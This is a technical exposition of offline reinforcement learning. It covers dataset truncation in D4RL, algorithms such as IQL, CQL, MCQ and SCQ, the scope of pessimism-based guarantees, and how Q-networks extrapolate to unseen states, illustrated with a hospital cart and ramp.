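The third method is the default in D4RL. D4RL flags terminations, such as a fall, separately from timeouts, but its files hold only one state and one action per row, so the next state has to come from the following row. At a timeout, that row belongs to a different recording. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.datasets.d4rl*, D4RL's loading function therefore discards the last step of each trajectory unless the user changes a setting.

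In a recording of five steps through states $s_1$ to $s_5$, the loader drops the fifth row and keeps the fourth, which leads from $s_4$ to $s_5$. This removes the driver's action in $s_5$, so $s_5$ now occurs only as a next state. The backup for the fourth step therefore uses a value at $s_5$ that was not trained on any recorded action. The default avoids a false ending, but it makes the dataset incoherent even though the recording contained an action at $s_5$.

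DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement learning library, calls the D4RL function without changing the setting, so it has the same behavior. So does the loader in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, if D4RL is installed. Otherwise the loader downloads the data itself, marks timeouts as endings by default and overwrites the next state with zeros. A learner that stops its backup at that mark gets the target of 1. So two people can train the same algorithm on the same benchmark and get different errors at the cut-off points.

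In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied untrained next states in model-based methods, which learn a simulator from the dataset and use it to generate short synthetic recordings. Some states are reachable only in the last step of such a recording, so they appear as next states but never as starting states. When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned simulator with the true one, which should have helped, the existing methods failed completely on most tasks. The Q-values grew so large that only rewards of around $10^8$ could have explained them, while the sampled rewards stayed below 10. In a small test environment, correcting the values at the untrained states alone fixed the problem.

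Ordinary logs are a milder case. In a recording of 1,000 steps, only about one transition in 1,000 has a next state at which the value function is never trained, and for a robot that runs at a steady pace, that state looks much like hundreds of earlier ones. Cutting the same log into ten-step clips makes roughly one target in ten depend on such a state. BCQ, TD3+BC and CQL also restrain the actions that the backup can exploit, which the basic model-based procedure does not. So the claim that backups never query unseen states is nearly right for long, complete recordings. It becomes less accurate as the recordings get shorter, and is least accurate when the states at the cut-off point resemble nothing else in the data.

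### Implicit Q-learning: an upper average of recorded actions

CQL still evaluates actions that are not in the dataset, both in its targets and in its penalty. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) asked whether an algorithm could learn good values without evaluating such actions.

The easy way is to use the recorded next action in the backup instead of a maximum. This gives the value of the behavior policy, including its mistakes. Kostrikov and colleagues show this weakness in a U-shaped maze with one optimal recording and 99 recordings of random moves. With the recorded next actions, the estimated values fell much too fast with distance from the goal, and the resulting policy was poor. They wanted the value of the best recorded action. But taking a maximum over the recorded actions at each state fails when states are continuous,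 because almost every state occurs only once, with one action.

Their solution is to train a second network, $V(s)$, on the Q-values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L_2^\tau\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)\big], \qquad L_2^\tau(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$ this is ordinary regression, and $V$ is the average Q-value of the recorded actions. With $\tau = 0.9$, an underestimate is penalized nine times as heavily as an equally large overestimate, so $V$ moves toward the Q-values of the best recorded actions. Statisticians call the result an expectile. $V$ is a smooth function of the state, so it pools actions from neighboring states even though each exact state occurs only once.

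At the junction, the two recorded actions have Q-values of 10 and 8. The table gives the expectile when going straight is common and when it is rare.

| $\tau$ | Straight in 3 of 4 recordings | Straight in 1 of 10 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.50 | 8.20 |
| 0.7 | 9.75 | 8.41 |
| 0.9 | 9.93 | 9.00 |
| 0.99 | 9.99 | 9.83 |

As $\tau$ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the highest Q-value among supported actions, and Kostrikov and colleagues prove that the learned values then approach the best values the data support. The regression gets harder as $\tau$ rises, so they used 0.7 for the simulated running robots and 0.9 for the mazes. At those settings, a good action that few drivers took gets too little weight. This is also a form of conservatism, but it depends on how often an action occurs, not on how uncertain its value is.

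### The in-sample backup

The Q-network then trains with squared error on the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. For the corridor step, with $\tau = 0.9$ and going straight as the common choice, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 9.93 = 9.94$. The network's value of 15 for the ramp does not affect this target, because the backup takes no maximum and evaluates no action at the next state.

IQL uses a second network because, as Kostrikov and colleagues explain, applying the lopsided error directly to the Bellman target would overvalue actions that sometimes lead to good states by luck. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 20 one time in ten and to a state worth 0 otherwise. Its average outcome is 2, but the 0.9 expectile over the outcomes is 10, so it would rank above an action that reliably gives 5. IQL therefore takes the expectile only over actions, in $V$, and averages over the outcomes with the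 ordinary squared error in $Q$.

IQL is conservative only in that it avoids evaluating unseen actions during training. It does not penalize their values, so the ramp keeps whatever value the Q-network happens to produce. Choosing the action with the highest value in the trained Q-network at the junction could still lead onto the ramp.

Cut-off recordings also affect IQL. It does not need to make up an action at a final next state, but it still uses $V(s')$. Because $V$ is trained only at states with a recorded action, its value there is extrapolated from other states, as it is in the other three algorithms.

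### From values to a policy

Since IQL learns values without a policy, it needs a separate step to get one (policy extraction). It imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones, a technique called advantage-weighted regression. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\,\log\pi(a|s)\Big]$$

The difference $Q - V$ is the advantage of an action over the state's value. The parameter $\beta$, unrelated to the subscript in $\pi_\beta$, sets how strongly the advantage counts.

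With $\tau = 0.7$, the junction has $V = 9.75$, so going straight has an advantage of 0.25 and going left of $-1.75$. If $\beta = 0$, the policy copies the drivers and goes straight 75% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are 1.13 and 0.42, and the policy goes straight 89% of the time. With $\beta = 3$, which Kostrikov and colleagues used for the running robots, the weights are 2.12 and 0.005, and the cart practically always goes straight. Multiplying all rewards by ten is equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by ten, so the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the reward scale. Kostrikov and colleagues rescaled the rewards for those robots and capped the weights at 100 so that a few actions could not dominate.

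The ramp gets no weight because no driver took it, but the policy can still choose actions that aren't in the data. Kostrikov and colleagues use a normal distribution for the policy, which has only one peak. If passing the corridor's pillar on the left is as good as passing it on the right, the peak lands between the two and the cart hits the pillar. The same would happen with TD3+BC's imitation term alone. TD3+BC's critic can influence the outcome, for better or worse, but in IQL the value of steering into the pillar has no effect on the policy.

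*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) notes that one can also replace the extraction step by training an actor on IQL's values with a loss like TD3+BC's. This actor is updated by gradient ascent on the Q-network at its own actions, so it can exploit errors that IQL never corrected. The errors it exploits don't spread to the values, because IQL trains those without using the policy.

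In the comparison by Kostrikov and colleagues, the three algorithms had almost the same total score on nine datasets from running robots: 692.4 for IQL, 698.5 for CQL and 677.4 for TD3+BC. On six maze datasets, IQL scored 378.0 in total, CQL 303.6 and TD3+BC 163.8. The recordings from the larger mazes contain few or no complete good routes, so the learner has to join pieces of different recordings, and a high $\tau$ was crucial on these datasets. On one of the two small-maze datasets, however, CQL scored 84.0 and IQL 62.2. IQL trained in 20 minutes and CQL in 80, with both written in the same fast framework.

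### Milder penalties

Like CQL, two later methods train the values of doubtful actions, but more gently. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MCQ, which gives each action from the current policy a target value instead of constantly pushing its value down. A generator like BCQ's proposes several supported actions, and the highest Q-value among them becomes the target. At the junction, the ramp's value would fall from 15 to about 10, the value of going straight, and stay there.

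Giving the ramp a value of 10 does no harm in the backup, which would have used 10 anyway. But it leaves the policy nearly indifferent between going straight and taking the ramp, whose true value might be $-20$. The theoretical version subtracts a small margin so that the supported action has the higher value. The practical version drops the margin because the best of a few samples is usually a little below the true best. Lyu and colleagues accept high values for untried actions as long as they stay below that of the best supported action, because a sharp drop in value at the edge of the data hampers learning.

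*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (SCQ; Shimizu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) pushes values down without limit, but only for actions far from the recorded ones. The rationale is that neural networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly. A generator tries to reconstruct the policy's action, and the action counts as out-of-distribution if the reconstruction error exceeds the average error over the dataset. Unless all the errors are equal, some recorded actions have above-average error, so the method can penalize them too. The squared error at recorded actions limits the effect of this penalty.

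"Far" in SCQ means far in action space. The penalty applies at states drawn from the dataset, as in CQL, so it doesn't apply at a state on the ramp, however strange that state is. MCQ covers slightly more states, because its algorithm applies the target values at both $s$ and $s'$ in each recorded transition, including the last state of a cut-off recording. The target at that last state comes from the generator's guesses and the Q-network's own scores for them, so it stops untried actions from standing out but doesn't tie their common level to any reward. Neither method trains a value at a state that no recording reached.

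### The four algorithms side by side

Every restriction in the table applies during training, at states from the dataset. Only BCQ's filter also runs after deployment, and it uses a generator trained on those states.

| Method | What it restricts | At which states | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | The candidate actions: proposals from a generator, plus a bounded shift | Recorded $s$ when training the generator, $s'$ in the backup | Q-values of actions the generator does not propose; the proposals themselves at unseen states |
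| TD3+BC | The distance between the actor's action and the recorded one | Recorded $s$ | Q-values of unrecorded actions; the actor's action at unseen states |
| CQL | Q-values of high-valued actions, relative to those of recorded actions | Recorded $s$ | The policy, apart from the effect of the lowered values; Q-values and actions at unseen states |
| IQL | The actions that enter value learning and imitation: recorded ones only | Recorded $s$, with $V$ read at $s'$ | Q-values of unrecorded actions; policy outputs that fall between recorded actions; values and actions at unseen states |

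## What the guarantees promise, and for which states

Theorems about pessimistic methods come in two main forms. Some guarantee that a policy's estimated value does not exceed its true value at any state in the dataset. Others bound how much return the learned policy loses, averaged over the states where episodes start. Neither covers a cart that somebody has pushed onto a ramp that is absent from the dataset and never reached from the assumed starting states.

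### The lower bound of conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues prove a separate bound for each version of their penalty. If the penalty only pushes values down and $\alpha$ is large enough, every Q-value at a state in the dataset ends up at or below the truth (their Theorem 3.1). For the version that also pushes recorded actions up, Theorem 3.2 bounds only the policy's average value at a state:

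$$\hat V^\pi(s) \le V^\pi(s) - \alpha\Big[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1} D\Big](s) + \Big[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{|\mathcal{D}|}}\Big](s) \quad \text{for all } s \in \mathcal{D}$$

If the distribution $\mu$ of penalized actions equals the policy $\pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimated value is at most the true value minus a penalty term, plus a sampling term.

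The quantity $D$ in the penalty term measures how far the policy departs from the drivers at one state:

$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

At the junction, a policy that copies the drivers' split of 75% straight and 25% left has $D = 0$. One that always goes straight has $D = 1/0.75 - 1 = 0.33$, and one that always turns left has $D = 1/0.25 - 1 = 3$.

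The factor $(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$ turns an amount per state into a discounted total over the future, where $P^\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy. The factor equals $I + \gamma P^\pi + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 + \dots$, so it adds the amount at the current state, the discounted amount expected one step later, and so on. With $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $D = 0.33$ at every step, the penalty lowers the estimate by 3.3.

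The sampling term accounts for chance variation in the recordings. $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of recordings at each state, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and the constant $C$ depends on how much rewards and transitions vary and on the confidence level. If $C = R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and every state has 100 recordings, the sampling error is $1/(0.1 \times 10) = 1$ per state. When $D = 0.33$, $\alpha$ has to exceed about 3 for the penalty to outweigh this error, or about 0.3 with 10,000 recordings per state.

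If the policy copies the drivers exactly at some state, the penalty there is zero and no finite $\alpha$ meets the theorem's condition. The estimate can then be too high if the recorded outcomes there happened to be unusually good.

### The conditions behind "for all states"

To simplify the derivation, Kumar and colleagues assume that the recordings at every state in the dataset include every action at least once, so at the junction somebody must have turned right onto the ramp. This excludes unseen actions, which the algorithm is meant to handle. The exclusion matters little in a table of Q-values, because the estimate for the ramp keeps falling and stays below the true value. Kumar and colleagues also extend the bound on the policy's value to linear models and, using a theory of very wide networks called the neural tangent kernel, to neural networks.

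States outside the dataset affect the bound through the chance of reaching them from states inside it. With no recordings, the sampling term would divide by zero, so Kumar and colleagues replace $1/\sqrt{|\mathcal{D}|}$ with a very large finite number, at least $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. In the example above, that is at least 20 instead of 0.1, which makes the sampling error at an unseen state at least 200 instead of 1. If the cart has a 1% chance of sliding onto the ramp at the next step, this adds at least $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 200 = 1.8$ to the sampling term at the junction, more than the junction's own contribution. So the theorem gives no guarantee for the ramp, and the chance of ending up there weakens its guarantee for the junction.

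Two later theorems apply only at states in the dataset, although Kumar and colleagues write both "for all $s$". Theorem 3.3 states that the estimated value stays below the true value during training, provided that the policy changes slowly. Its condition contains the recorded frequencies $\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)$, which the paper defines only at states in the dataset. Theorem 3.4 states that CQL makes the estimated gap in value between recorded actions and the actions it penalizes larger than the true gap. This widening comes from the penalty, which also applies only at states in the dataset. Neither theorem can therefore support a claim about the ramp.

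The last result is that, with high probability, the learned policy's average return is at most $\zeta$ below the drivers'. The value of $\zeta$ depends on the sampling error, averaged over the states the learned policy would visit in the "empirical" decision process, a model built only from the recorded transitions. In that model, a cart can't slip onto the ramp if no recorded cart did. The bound is on average return, so it doesn't limit the loss in any particular state.

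### Pessimistic value iteration

A safely low value estimate does not show how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) bounds that shortfall for pessimistic value iteration, in episodes of $H$ steps with undiscounted rewards between 0 and 1.

The algorithm needs an uncertainty quantifier $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, a number that limits the error of the estimated backup at step $h$. With probability at least $1-\xi$, the estimate must lie within $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ of the true backup for all states, actions and steps at once. Working from the last step to the first, the algorithm then does the following:

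1. It estimates the backup for each state and action from the data.
2. It subtracts $\Gamma_h(s,a)$.
3. It limits the result to between 0 and the highest return still possible, $H-h+1$.
4. It picks the action with the highest result.

The subtraction protects against actions that look good only because of lucky samples. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a single decision. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of these worse actions appears only once in the data, with a reward of 1, its average is 1, and a learner that picks the highest average will prefer it to the best action.

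For an action recorded $n$ times, they subtract a penalty of $\sqrt{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)/(2n)}$ from the estimate, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With two actions and $\delta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.14 for an action recorded 100 times and 1.36 for an action recorded once. The best action then scores 0.36 and the lucky one $-0.36$. Jin and colleagues call the problem spurious correlation, because the same accident in the data both raises an action's estimate and makes the policy choose it.

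Their bound on the lost return, for an episode that starts in state $x$, is:

$$V^{\pi^*}(x) - V^{\hat\pi}(x) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\,\big|\,s_1 = x\big]$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ is the best possible one. The expectation follows $\pi^*$, so the bound depends only on the uncertainty along that policy's path. The bound holds because no estimate is too high, so the learned policy earns at least its estimated value. Along the path of $\pi^*$, the estimate at each step is at most $2\Gamma_h$ too low, with one $\Gamma_h$ from the estimation error and one from the subtraction. Since the algorithm picks the actions with the highest estimates, its policy falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most the expected sum of those amounts.

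For a three-step delivery whose best route has uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the bound is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. Turning onto the ramp may have an uncertainty of 3, but this isn't included in the sum because the best route avoids the ramp. If the best route did use the ramp, the bound would be at least 6, which is uninformative because a three-step delivery can't lose more than 3.

Unlike CQL's first two theorems, this bound covers every start state $x$, including the ramp. It also doesn't assume that the data cover the environment well. But the bound can be useless for some states. If the algorithm uses a table in which nothing links one state to another, and the data contain no recordings on the ramp, the only safe uncertainty there is the full range of possible returns. The bound for an episode that starts on the ramp then exceeds the most that the cart could lose.

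On the ramp, subtracting the full range and cutting off the result at 0 gives every action the value 0. This is a correct lower bound for both braking and accelerating, but the tie gives the algorithm no basis for choosing between them.

### Covering only what the best policy visits

The bound in terms of uncertainty becomes easier to apply with a condition on the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues use single-policy concentrability. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that a policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ the probability that a recorded transition has that state and action. ($\mu$ is not CQL's distribution of penalized actions here.) The coefficient $C^\pi$ is the smallest number for which

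$$d^\pi(s,a) \le C^\pi \mu(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

and $C^*$ is the coefficient of the best policy. If the best policy spends 4% of its time going straight at the junction and the same move makes up 1% of the data, $C^*$ is at least 4. With data from the best policy itself, $C^*$ is 1. If the best policy needs a move that has no chance of appearing in the data, $C^*$ is infinite.

The data need not contain the ramp, because the best policy never goes there and the condition there is just $0 \le 0$. Many earlier analyses required a finite coefficient for every possible policy, including one that turns right whenever it can. That requirement fails if the data omit the ramp.

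Rashidinejad and colleagues analyze a form of value iteration that subtracts a penalty for rarely recorded actions. For $S$ states and $N$ recorded transitions, and leaving out a constant and logarithmic factors, its expected loss satisfies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\big] \lesssim \min\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\; \sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}}\right), \qquad J(\pi) = \sum_s \rho(s)\,V^\pi(s)$$

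The distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of starting in each state. With 1,000 states, $C^* = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound on the loss falls to 1 at about 200 million transitions, and the largest possible loss is 10. This data requirement is probably too cautious. Rashidinejad and colleagues expect that a finer penalty would remove a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ from it, reducing it to about 2 million. They also prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$ when the data come almost entirely from the best policy.

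Rashidinejad and colleagues' proof for one-step decisions shows how an average-case bound deals with missing data. At some states, the dataset may by chance not contain the best action. They write that there is then "absolutely no basis" for their method to find it. They bound the resulting loss by showing that such states are rare.

Suppose $C^* = 2$ and $N = 10{,}000$. If 1% of episodes start in a state, its best action makes up at least 0.5% of the data, so the chance that it is missing is at most $0.995^{10{,}000}$, which is practically zero. If only 0.01% of episodes start in a state, its best action may be missing with a probability of up to 61%, but with rewards between 0 and 1, that state can add at most 0.00006 to the average loss. The sum over all states is at most on the order of $C^*S/N$. This bound on the average is sound only if the states where the method has no information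 are as rare in use as $\rho$ assumes, because the method may choose badly in every one of them.

### Two carts with the same guarantee

Two policies can agree everywhere except on the ramp, where one brakes the cart and the other accelerates it. Under $\rho$, no episode starts on the ramp, and neither policy takes the cart there from a state where episodes do start. Since $J$ averages returns only over episodes that start according to $\rho$, it is the same for both policies, and any bound on lost average return that holds for one also holds for the other.

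The algorithm that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyze can produce either cart. It starts with a value of 0 for each state and a policy that picks the most frequently recorded action. It changes the value and the policy at a state only when the new penalized value is higher. On the ramp, no action has been recorded, and the penalty keeps the new value below 0 in every round, so the initial policy stays in place there. With all counts at zero, that policy depends on how the program breaks ties. Programs typically choose the first action on the list, so the cart accelerates if "accelerate" is listed before "brake".

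Now suppose that porters in the hospital leave carts on the ramp, so 2% of episodes start there. In those episodes, the braking cart loses nothing and the accelerating cart loses 100. (The theorems use rewards between 0 and 1, but rescaling changes only the units.) The accelerating cart's average loss is $0.02 \times 100 = 2$ per episode, which the bound didn't include.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the starting distribution was wrong. If $\rho$ had put 2% on the ramp, $C^*$ would be infinite unless the data included the best action there. Rashidinejad and colleagues also describe a relaxed version in which the coverage condition may fail on state-action pairs that together take up at most a share $\xi$ of the best policy's time, with an extra loss that depends on $\xi$. So the theory can account for the ramp only if somebody knows beforehand how often carts will end up there.

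Even with the right distribution, the bound limits only the average loss. Losing 100 in one episode out of 50 gives the same average as losing 2 in every episode, but a hospital would not regard them as the same. The tabular guarantee for BCQ is also limited because it requires the dataset to contain the start state. Theorems that bound how often a policy leaves the data don't establish what it does once it has left, such as whether the cart brakes on the ramp.

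### When structure reaches beyond the data

A lower bound can say something useful about an unseen state if an assumption connects that state to recorded ones. Jin and colleagues work this out for linear Markov decision processes. In such a process, a known list of $d$ numbers, the feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, describes each state-action pair, and both the expected reward and the probabilities of the next states are linear functions of it. The uncertainty is then:

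$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = \sum_{\tau=1}^{K}\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\,\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top + I$$

The sum runs over the $K$ recorded episodes, and the scale $\beta$ grows with $d$ and $H$. The matrix $\Lambda_h$ measures how much data lies in each direction of feature space. A state-action pair missing from the data can therefore have low uncertainty if its features combine those of well-recorded pairs.

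Suppose a move's two features are the proportions in which it resembles driving on flat ground and driving on a steep slope. The hospital's ramp is moderately steep, so a move on it has features $(0.5, 0.5)$. The dataset contains 99 moves with features $(1, 0)$ from the corridors and 99 with features $(0, 1)$ from a steep slope elsewhere, all at the same step of the episode. Both diagonal entries of $\Lambda_h$ are then 100, and the uncertainty on the ramp is $\beta\sqrt{0.25/100 + 0.25/100} = 0.07\beta$. Without the steep-slope moves, the second entry is 1, and the uncertainty is $\beta\sqrt{0.25/100 + 0.25} = 0.50\beta$.

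If the features also distinguish braking from accelerating, and the data cover both actions on the flat and on the steep slope, the algorithm gets a separate lower bound for each action on the ramp. With enough data it can learn to brake there, even though no cart has been on the ramp. Jin and colleagues also show that if the data cover, in feature space, the best policy's path from every start state, recorded or not, then the lost return from each of those states is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. They prove that no algorithm can do better on linear processes with the same data, apart from factors that depend on $d$ and $H$.

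This guarantee does extend to states outside the dataset, but it depends on features that are chosen beforehand and must describe the environment exactly. If the wheels begin to slip at some angle between flat and steep, a move on the ramp is not a mixture of moves on flat and steep ground, and the bound there may be false. The recordings would not reveal this, because none of them come from an intermediate slope.

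### Guarantees for new environments

One can also assume that the new environment resembles a sample of old ones, instead of linking states through features. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for a policy that has to work in environments it has no data from. For the cart, this might mean training on recordings from many hospitals and then working in another one.

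The bound holds when the training environments are independent random draws from the same distribution as the test environments and all share one start state. Each recording is labeled with its environment, and the algorithm has an uncertainty quantifier like that of Jin and colleagues for each environment. The bound is small only if the data from each environment cover the path of the best policy, meaning the single policy with the highest average return over all environments, since one policy generally can't be optimal in each of them.

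The labels matter because merged data can mislead a learner that lacks them. Wang and colleagues describe two environments with a single decision and three actions. Averaged over both environments, the first and third actions give a reward of 0 and the middle action gives 0.5. But the first and third actions were each recorded only in the environment where they do well, so in the merged data they always give 1, while the middle action gives 0. A learner without labels will therefore choose the first or the third. Wang and colleagues prove that merged data without labels look exactly like data from one "average" environment, so an ordinary offline algorithm will learn the best policy for an environment that may not exist.

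Their first algorithm avoids this by estimating a candidate policy's value pessimistically in each training environment separately. It then picks the policy with the highest average estimate. With $n$ training environments, the lost return has the bound:

$$7\sqrt{\frac{2\log(6\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{i,\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_{i,h}(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The first part comes from having seen only $n$ environments, and $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many policies the algorithm may choose from. If any policy is allowed, $\log\mathcal{N}$ grows in proportion to the number of states, so the number of training environments has to grow with it. The second part is the bound of Jin and colleagues, averaged over the training environments.

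Their second algorithm updates one policy on each environment in turn and returns a random one of the resulting $n$ policies. The first term of its bound, $10\sqrt{H^2\log|\mathcal{A}|/n}$, doesn't depend on the number of states, but the bound holds only with a probability of at least 2/3. With ten steps and three actions, reducing this term to 0.5 takes about 44,000 training environments, where the maximum possible loss is 10. So far, the theorems establish a principle but aren't a practical basis for planning a fleet of carts.

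Wang and colleagues contrast their goal, a policy that does well on average over environments, with that of robust reinforcement learning, which looks for the best policy in the worst environment. A rare environment has little weight in the average. If one hospital in 50 has a ramp on which the policy loses 100, that hospital adds 2 to the average loss, the same as when porters parked the cart there. The guarantee covers policies in hospitals that no recording came from, because such hospitals are common in the distribution or resemble those that are, but it doesn't limit the loss in any one of them.

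Symmetry can also substitute for data. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) proves that infinitely wide value networks can lead to optimal actions in new variants of a task if the policy is already optimal in the training variants and the networks' pessimism respects the task's symmetries.

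## What the value network predicts at unseen states

The theorems give no useful number for the ramp, but a trained Q-network still outputs one there. That output is a side effect of fitting the network's weights to the corridors, and CQL's penalty can change it only through those shared weights.

### Two lines that cross

Suppose the state is a single number $s$, the steepness of the floor, on a scale where the steepest recorded floor is 1. The drivers always went at walking pace. Nobody drove at full speed, so CQL pushed the value of full speed down. After training, the Q-values at recorded states are:

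$$Q(s,\text{walking pace}) = 1 + 0.2s, \qquad Q(s,\text{full speed}) = 0.5 + 0.5s$$

Both rise with $s$, perhaps because the steeper stretches happened to lie closer to the delivery point. If the network simply continues the two lines, it gives these values:

| Steepness $s$ | Walking pace | Full speed | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Walking pace |
| 1 (edge of the data) | 1.2 | 1.0 | Walking pace |
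| 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | Tie |
| 3 (the ramp) | 1.6 | 2.0 | Full speed |

The penalty works as intended at every recorded state, where the predicted value of walking pace is at least 0.2 higher than that of the penalized action. On the ramp, however, the network predicts 2.0 for the penalized action and 1.6 for walking pace.

A stronger penalty moves the crossing point without removing it. If CQL lowers the value of full speed by another 1 at every recorded state, the line becomes $-0.5 + 0.5s$, and the two lines cross at $s = 5$. Two straight lines with different slopes always cross. The penalty compares values at recorded states, so it does not directly control where they cross.

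Lowering the predicted value at a recorded state can raise it at an unseen one. A line through the values $y_0$ at $s=0$ and $y_1$ at $s=1$ reaches $3y_1 - 2y_0$ at $s=3$, on the ramp. For full speed, $y_0 = 0.5$ and $y_1 = 1$, so the prediction there is $3 \times 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 2$. If the penalty lowers only the value at $s=0$, from 0.5 to 0.3, the prediction on the ramp rises to 2.4.

Very wide neural networks follow a similar rule. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, use a known result for a network trained to convergence with squared error on inputs $X$ and targets $Y$. Its prediction at a new input $x^*$, averaged over random starting weights, is:

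$$\mathbb{E}[f(x^*)] = \Theta(x^*,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

The neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ measures how much adjusting the network at $x'$ changes its output at $x$. The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training targets, with weights that depend on the architecture and where the inputs lie. For the straight line, $\Theta(x,x') = 1 + xx'$, and the weights at $s=3$ are $-2$ and $3$.

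The formula assumes fixed targets, but Q-learning updates its targets during training and CQL's penalty is not a target, so the formula describes offline reinforcement learning only approximately. It still shows that, because the network uses the same weights for every state, a penalty at recorded states also changes the value on the ramp, by an amount and in a direction that nobody chose.

An update can also change the network's output more at distant inputs than at nearby ones. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) maps the kernel of a wide two-layer network with two inputs. The kernel is larger for points far from a given data point than for nearby points, so updates tend to push up outputs at the extremes of the input range.

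### Why the lines are straight

The crossing depends on the assumption that the network continues in straight lines. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives good reason to expect this from ordinary feedforward networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is made up of linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear, and the paper shows that this tends to happen soon after the data end.

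"How Neural Networks Extrapolate: From Feedforward to Graph Neural Networks" proves that, for two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error in the infinite-width regime, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant along any direction from the origin. The difference between the slope and that constant shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance from the origin. The paper also reports experiments with finite networks trained on several nonlinear functions. Straight lines fitted to their predictions outside the training range had $R^2$ above 0.99 across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes.

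Extrapolating in a straight line is accurate only if the true function is linear. The networks did well on linear functions but failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root ones. Even for a linear function, accurate extrapolation requires training data in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input dimension never varied in training, or when some dimensions took values of only one sign.

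Hospital corridors do not meet this condition. If all the recorded floors are flat, tilt never varies in the data, so the network cannot learn its effect from them.

Xu and colleagues studied regression and graph tasks, not reinforcement learning, so applying their result to a Q-network is an inference. If the network has one output per action and each output becomes a straight line, then far enough in any direction the action with the steepest upward slope ranks first. The margins between actions at recorded states affect how far away the ranking changes, but not which action ends up first.

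### Reversion to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report a different pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs, sketches and rotated digits. The predictions tended toward a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was often close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction with the lowest average training loss. With squared error, that is the average training target.

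A small model was trained to tell the test inputs from the training inputs, as a measure of how strange the test inputs were. The more easily it told them apart, the closer the tested networks' predictions came to the constant. The trend held for three loss functions, and for convolutional networks and transformers. Models that predict both a mean and a variance gave larger variances on strange inputs, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink toward zero.

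They argue that the weight matrices of a trained network respond strongly to only a narrow set of directions in its internal features. The features of unfamiliar inputs fall partly outside that set, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. This leaves the contribution of the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, that contribution was close to the optimal constant.

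In one experiment, a model similar to a Q-function was given an image and predicted the reward for each of ten labels and for abstaining. A correct label earned 1, a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. Each label is correct for a tenth of the images, so the average reward is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ for each label and 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, the predictions moved toward these averages, and the model abstained more often.

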